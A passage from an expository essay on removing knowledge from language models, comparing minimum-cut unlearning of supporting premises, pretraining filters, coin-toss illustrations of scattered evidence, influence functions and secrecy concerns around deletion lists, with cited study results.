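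### Choosing which premises to cut

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, supplied such a list. They used facts from the Harry Potter novels, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same father. Their method has three steps:

1. Starting from one end of the target fact, ask the model for related facts and follow them towards the other end. Names decoded from the model's internal states suggest further links that it did not mention.
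2. Have a language model check whether each chain really supports the target, and keep only chains whose facts the original model knows.
3. Find the minimum cut, using the model's confidence in each fact as the cost of deleting it.

They then compared deleting the target alone, the target with every supporting fact they had found, and the target with the minimum cut. They tested 100 targets in each of two models with about 30 billion parameters. The table covers one of the five unlearning methods they tried. The forgetting score is 1 if every derivation is broken and 0 if nothing has changed, and it can be negative if the model becomes more confident in the supporting facts. A derivation counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how much the model's confidence in its weakest fact has fallen. The other columns show how many answers about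 nearby facts stayed the same.

| Facts deleted | Qwen, forgetting | Qwen, nearby answers kept | Gemma, forgetting | Gemma, nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, with one method, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting that deleting everything did, and far fewer nearby answers were lost. With the other four methods, it preserved only 4 to 13 percentage points more of Qwen's nearby answers than deleting everything did. On Gemma, much of the support for the targets remained.

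One reason may be that the search missed derivations. It kept 1,376 on Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a reference graph the researchers built from the novels. Hiding more facts at once was also harder. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think missed derivations may partly explain this drop too.

The model's confidence in a fact is also a questionable measure of how much is lost by removing it. Keeping the facts with the highest confidence will tend to remove obscure ones. Losing those often does little harm, but a specialist may value them more than common knowledge.

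Other work supports testing with indirect questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that in most of the models tested, five unlearning methods left knowledge that was easier to recover through multi-hop questions than through single-hop ones. A test can also overstate how well a method works if the model barely knew the facts to begin with. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) raises this problem for rare entities and specialised relations.

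### Deleting before training instead

A developer who deletes knowledge from a trained model can question the model, look for surviving derivations of that knowledge, and try again. Filtering happens before training, so if the developer misses a derivation, the mistake may not show until after an expensive training run.

However, unlearning may only suppress the premises. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which suppressed knowledge came back after researchers trained the model on other, independent facts.

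The graph also describes a corpus less accurately than it describes a set of invented facts. Unlike a link in the graph, a page contains many facts, and the same fact can appear on thousands of pages in different words. Deleting the page that gives the Mill Theatre's address might also delete the theatre's history. If one page states two premises, deleting it removes both, so adding up a separate loss for each fact can give the wrong total. Filtering tokens instead of whole pages would reduce both problems.

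A developer could combine the approaches by searching an unfiltered model for derivations and then using the results to filter its successor's training corpus. The search would find only derivations from facts the first model had learned, so a larger successor might learn premises the search missed. None of these experiments tested this approach, because all of them deleted facts from models that had already learned them.

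### Why scattered hints resist deletion

The least-cost problem assumes that each derivation has a few necessary premises. A fact that follows from many weak hints has no such premises. Suppose a corpus records 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p* = 0.7. An ideal observer estimates *p* from the share of heads, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tosses. This is about 0.014 for 1,000 tosses. If a filter removes 900 of them at random, it rises only to about 0.046, because the error grows with the square root of the reduction. The difference between this coin and a fair one is 0.2, more than four times the new error, so the observer can still tell them apart.

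If any 100 of the 1,000 tosses are enough to reveal the bias, every group of 100 is a derivation in the removal problem. The filter must delete at least 901 tosses to break them all, but the 99 that could remain would be nearly as informative as 100. If only ten tosses remained, seven of them heads, the evidence would favour the biased coin by only about 2.3 to 1, but the filter would have removed 99% of the data.

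Selective deletion requires removing less data. If there are 700 heads and 300 tails, removing 400 heads leaves equal numbers, and the coin looks fair. But this gives the model a false belief instead of leaving it ignorant, which is a different kind of harm. It also works only because some of the tosses were tails. The distances to a hidden city all fit the same location, apart from small errors, so deleting some of them would do much less to suggest a wrong one.

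Language models are not ideal observers, and those in the coin experiment could often detect which way a coin was biased without giving the right probability. A model may also forget rare information between encounters in pretraining, so deleting 90% of the hints could leave too few for it to learn from. But if the model already assigns the hidden fact a high probability, a few hints would be enough. The calculation therefore measures how much information the filter left, and a developer would have to train a model to find out how much of that information it uses.

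### Influence functions

A developer who can't list the derivations might instead measure which texts make the model more likely to state *F*. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, give the standard formula:

influence of *x* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *f* is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Tokyo" after a question about Yoko Ono. *L* is the loss on the example *x*. ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. *H* describes how sharply the total loss curves, and so how strongly the other training data constrains each parameter. The influence is positive if learning more from *x* would make "Tokyo" more likely.

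The coin example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the only parameter is the estimated probability of heads, heads count as 1 and tails as 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the toss. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best estimate is 0.7. The formula then gives each head an influence of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and each tail an influence of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Dividing a head's influence by the number of tosses gives the predicted drop in the estimate when one head is deleted, 0.0003. The actual drop is almost the same, since 699/999 ≈ 0.6997.

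But the prediction is poor for large deletions. Adding up the influences of 400 heads predicts that removing them will lower the estimate to 0.58, but the true result is 0.50. Every head also has the same influence, so ranking the tosses can't identify a small set that matters most.

Separate derivations cause a similar problem. If the corpus implies Russ's workplace in two ways, one through the theatre and one through Hay, removing any one premise may barely change the answer even though the model depends on the premises collectively, because the other derivation still supplies it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one reason methods of this kind perform worse. It also describes conflicting results on whether these methods find the source of a fact better than a simple text search does.

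### Text that helps without stating anything

Filtering text by its influence on a model's capabilities could still catch material that other filters miss. Rathi and Radford write that some text builds a capability without containing the knowledge that makes up that capability. Their classifier looked for medical knowledge as a stand-in for text that improves medical ability, and they suggest filtering by influence directly as a possible next step.

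However, a training example can influence a model's answer without implying it. Matlin and colleagues describe work in which the most influential examples for a fact often did not state it, but made certain names or relations more likely in general. For instance, articles about other artists born in Tokyo could raise the probability of "Tokyo" in a question about Yoko Ono, even though they don't mention her. Deleting those articles might prevent a lucky guess without removing any of the facts from which the model could derive the answer.

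Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer can measure influence on a correct answer only in a model that has already learned from the data. Matlin and colleagues also warn that attribution becomes unreliable when the model does little better than chance. If a small test model can't combine two facts, its influence scores may not identify them as premises that a larger model could combine.

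### Whether influence has worked at scale

Computing the formula exactly is impractical for a language model, because the work of inverting *H* grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes approximations that compress the calculation enough to use it on models with 70 billion parameters, but they can be inaccurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods' predictions with the results of 400 runs that retrained GPT-2 on different parts of a fine-tuning set. Predictions from a method that works back through the whole training run had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with only 0.18 for the method best suited to very large datasets.

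Pretraining appears no easier. *STRIDE* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.09 to 0.15 for an older method on pretraining runs of models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, though the paper's new method did better.

Data-selection methods such as *BLISS* (2025) already use influence to choose pretraining text that improves a model. Removing an unwanted ability is harder. Coalson and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of predicting ordinary text.

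A much more effective method scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, and penalised the model for predicting the worst 2% of tokens. It cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten. But it trained the model against those tokens instead of only removing them, and toxic language, unlike an implication, is usually visible in the text.

The computation was manageable at that size. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one high-end processor with a billion-parameter model, or 7.5 hours with a smaller model and faster calculations. If the time scaled linearly, scoring the 500 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' first training phase would take about 3,750 processor-hours with the smaller model.

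Quirke and colleagues ran a test closer to the filtering problem. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien's filtered models on 130 million tokens, most of them from documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that most influenced the model's answers. The loss on the benchmark questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that measuring influence can find important tokens within a subject, but little evidence that it can find harmless-looking premises elsewhere, because the researchers had chosen nearly all the text for its subject.

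Nobody appears to have pretrained a large model on data filtered by influence to remove a body of knowledge, and it is unclear whether doing so would be worth the effort. Matlin and colleagues point out that Coalson's results do not show an advantage over a lightweight token classifier like Rathi and Radford's once the computation needed to calculate influence is included. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, simpler methods of finding harmful examples gave comparable results with about a tenth of the computation.

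### Classification by compilation

Governments faced a version of this problem before language models existed. US Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not. The connection must itself meet the ordinary standards for classification. The fish oil articles similarly revealed a connection only when combined.

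An official can classify the compilation and leave each item public, but a developer can't do the equivalent, because a training corpus is already a compilation and the model receives all of it. The developer can keep the association from the model only by removing some of the items, which also makes them unavailable for other uses.

The order also relies on an official who has seen the compilation, recognised the association and can describe the damage disclosure would do. It covers information the government owns or controls, so it doesn't prevent outsiders from assembling public facts. A filter likewise doesn't prevent a user from pasting the missing item into a prompt.

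### Knowing the implications in advance

The main objection to an implication-aware filter is that, unlike a topic filter, it requires its developer to know already what the data implies. In 1985 no developer could have listed the articles that together implied a connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, because nobody had published that connection.

The objection is weaker when the developer already knows the unwanted fact. The search can then work backwards from that fact instead of checking every pair of documents for something dangerous. It may still miss many of the ways to derive the fact. Wang and colleagues searched for support for known facts in a fictional world with a limited cast, and on Gemma they kept about half as many derivations as their reference graph contained. Scientific literature has no complete reference graph, so a developer couldn't tell how many derivations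 the search had missed.

A list of derivations is also sensitive. In the fish oil case, the list would reveal Swanson's discovery, while a topic filter's keyword list would reveal only that the developer was worried about Raynaud's disease. Software that produces such lists would carry a similar risk, since it would have to make the inferences that the developer wants to prevent. Matlin and colleagues raise a related concern that maps of which data supports which ability could help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model.

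Keeping the list secret may not be enough if the developer publishes the filtered corpus. Anyone with the original pages could compare the two and see what is missing. This comparison reveals more when the filter is precise, because nearly everything deleted is a premise. The developer could hide the real deletions among decoys, but adding nine decoy sets for every real one would make the collateral loss of harmless data about ten times as large. Keeping the corpus secret as well would make the decoys unnecessary, but outsiders would find it harder to check that the filter isn't a tool for censorship.

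The people who run the filter need less information than the people who design it. A minimum cut can remove as little as one premise from each derivation, so the deletion list might include Russ's employer but not Showing or the reason his job matters. A reader of that list would still have to find the other premise and the conclusion. That may not take long for a chain of two facts, but it would be much harder if the conclusion depends on several specialised ones.
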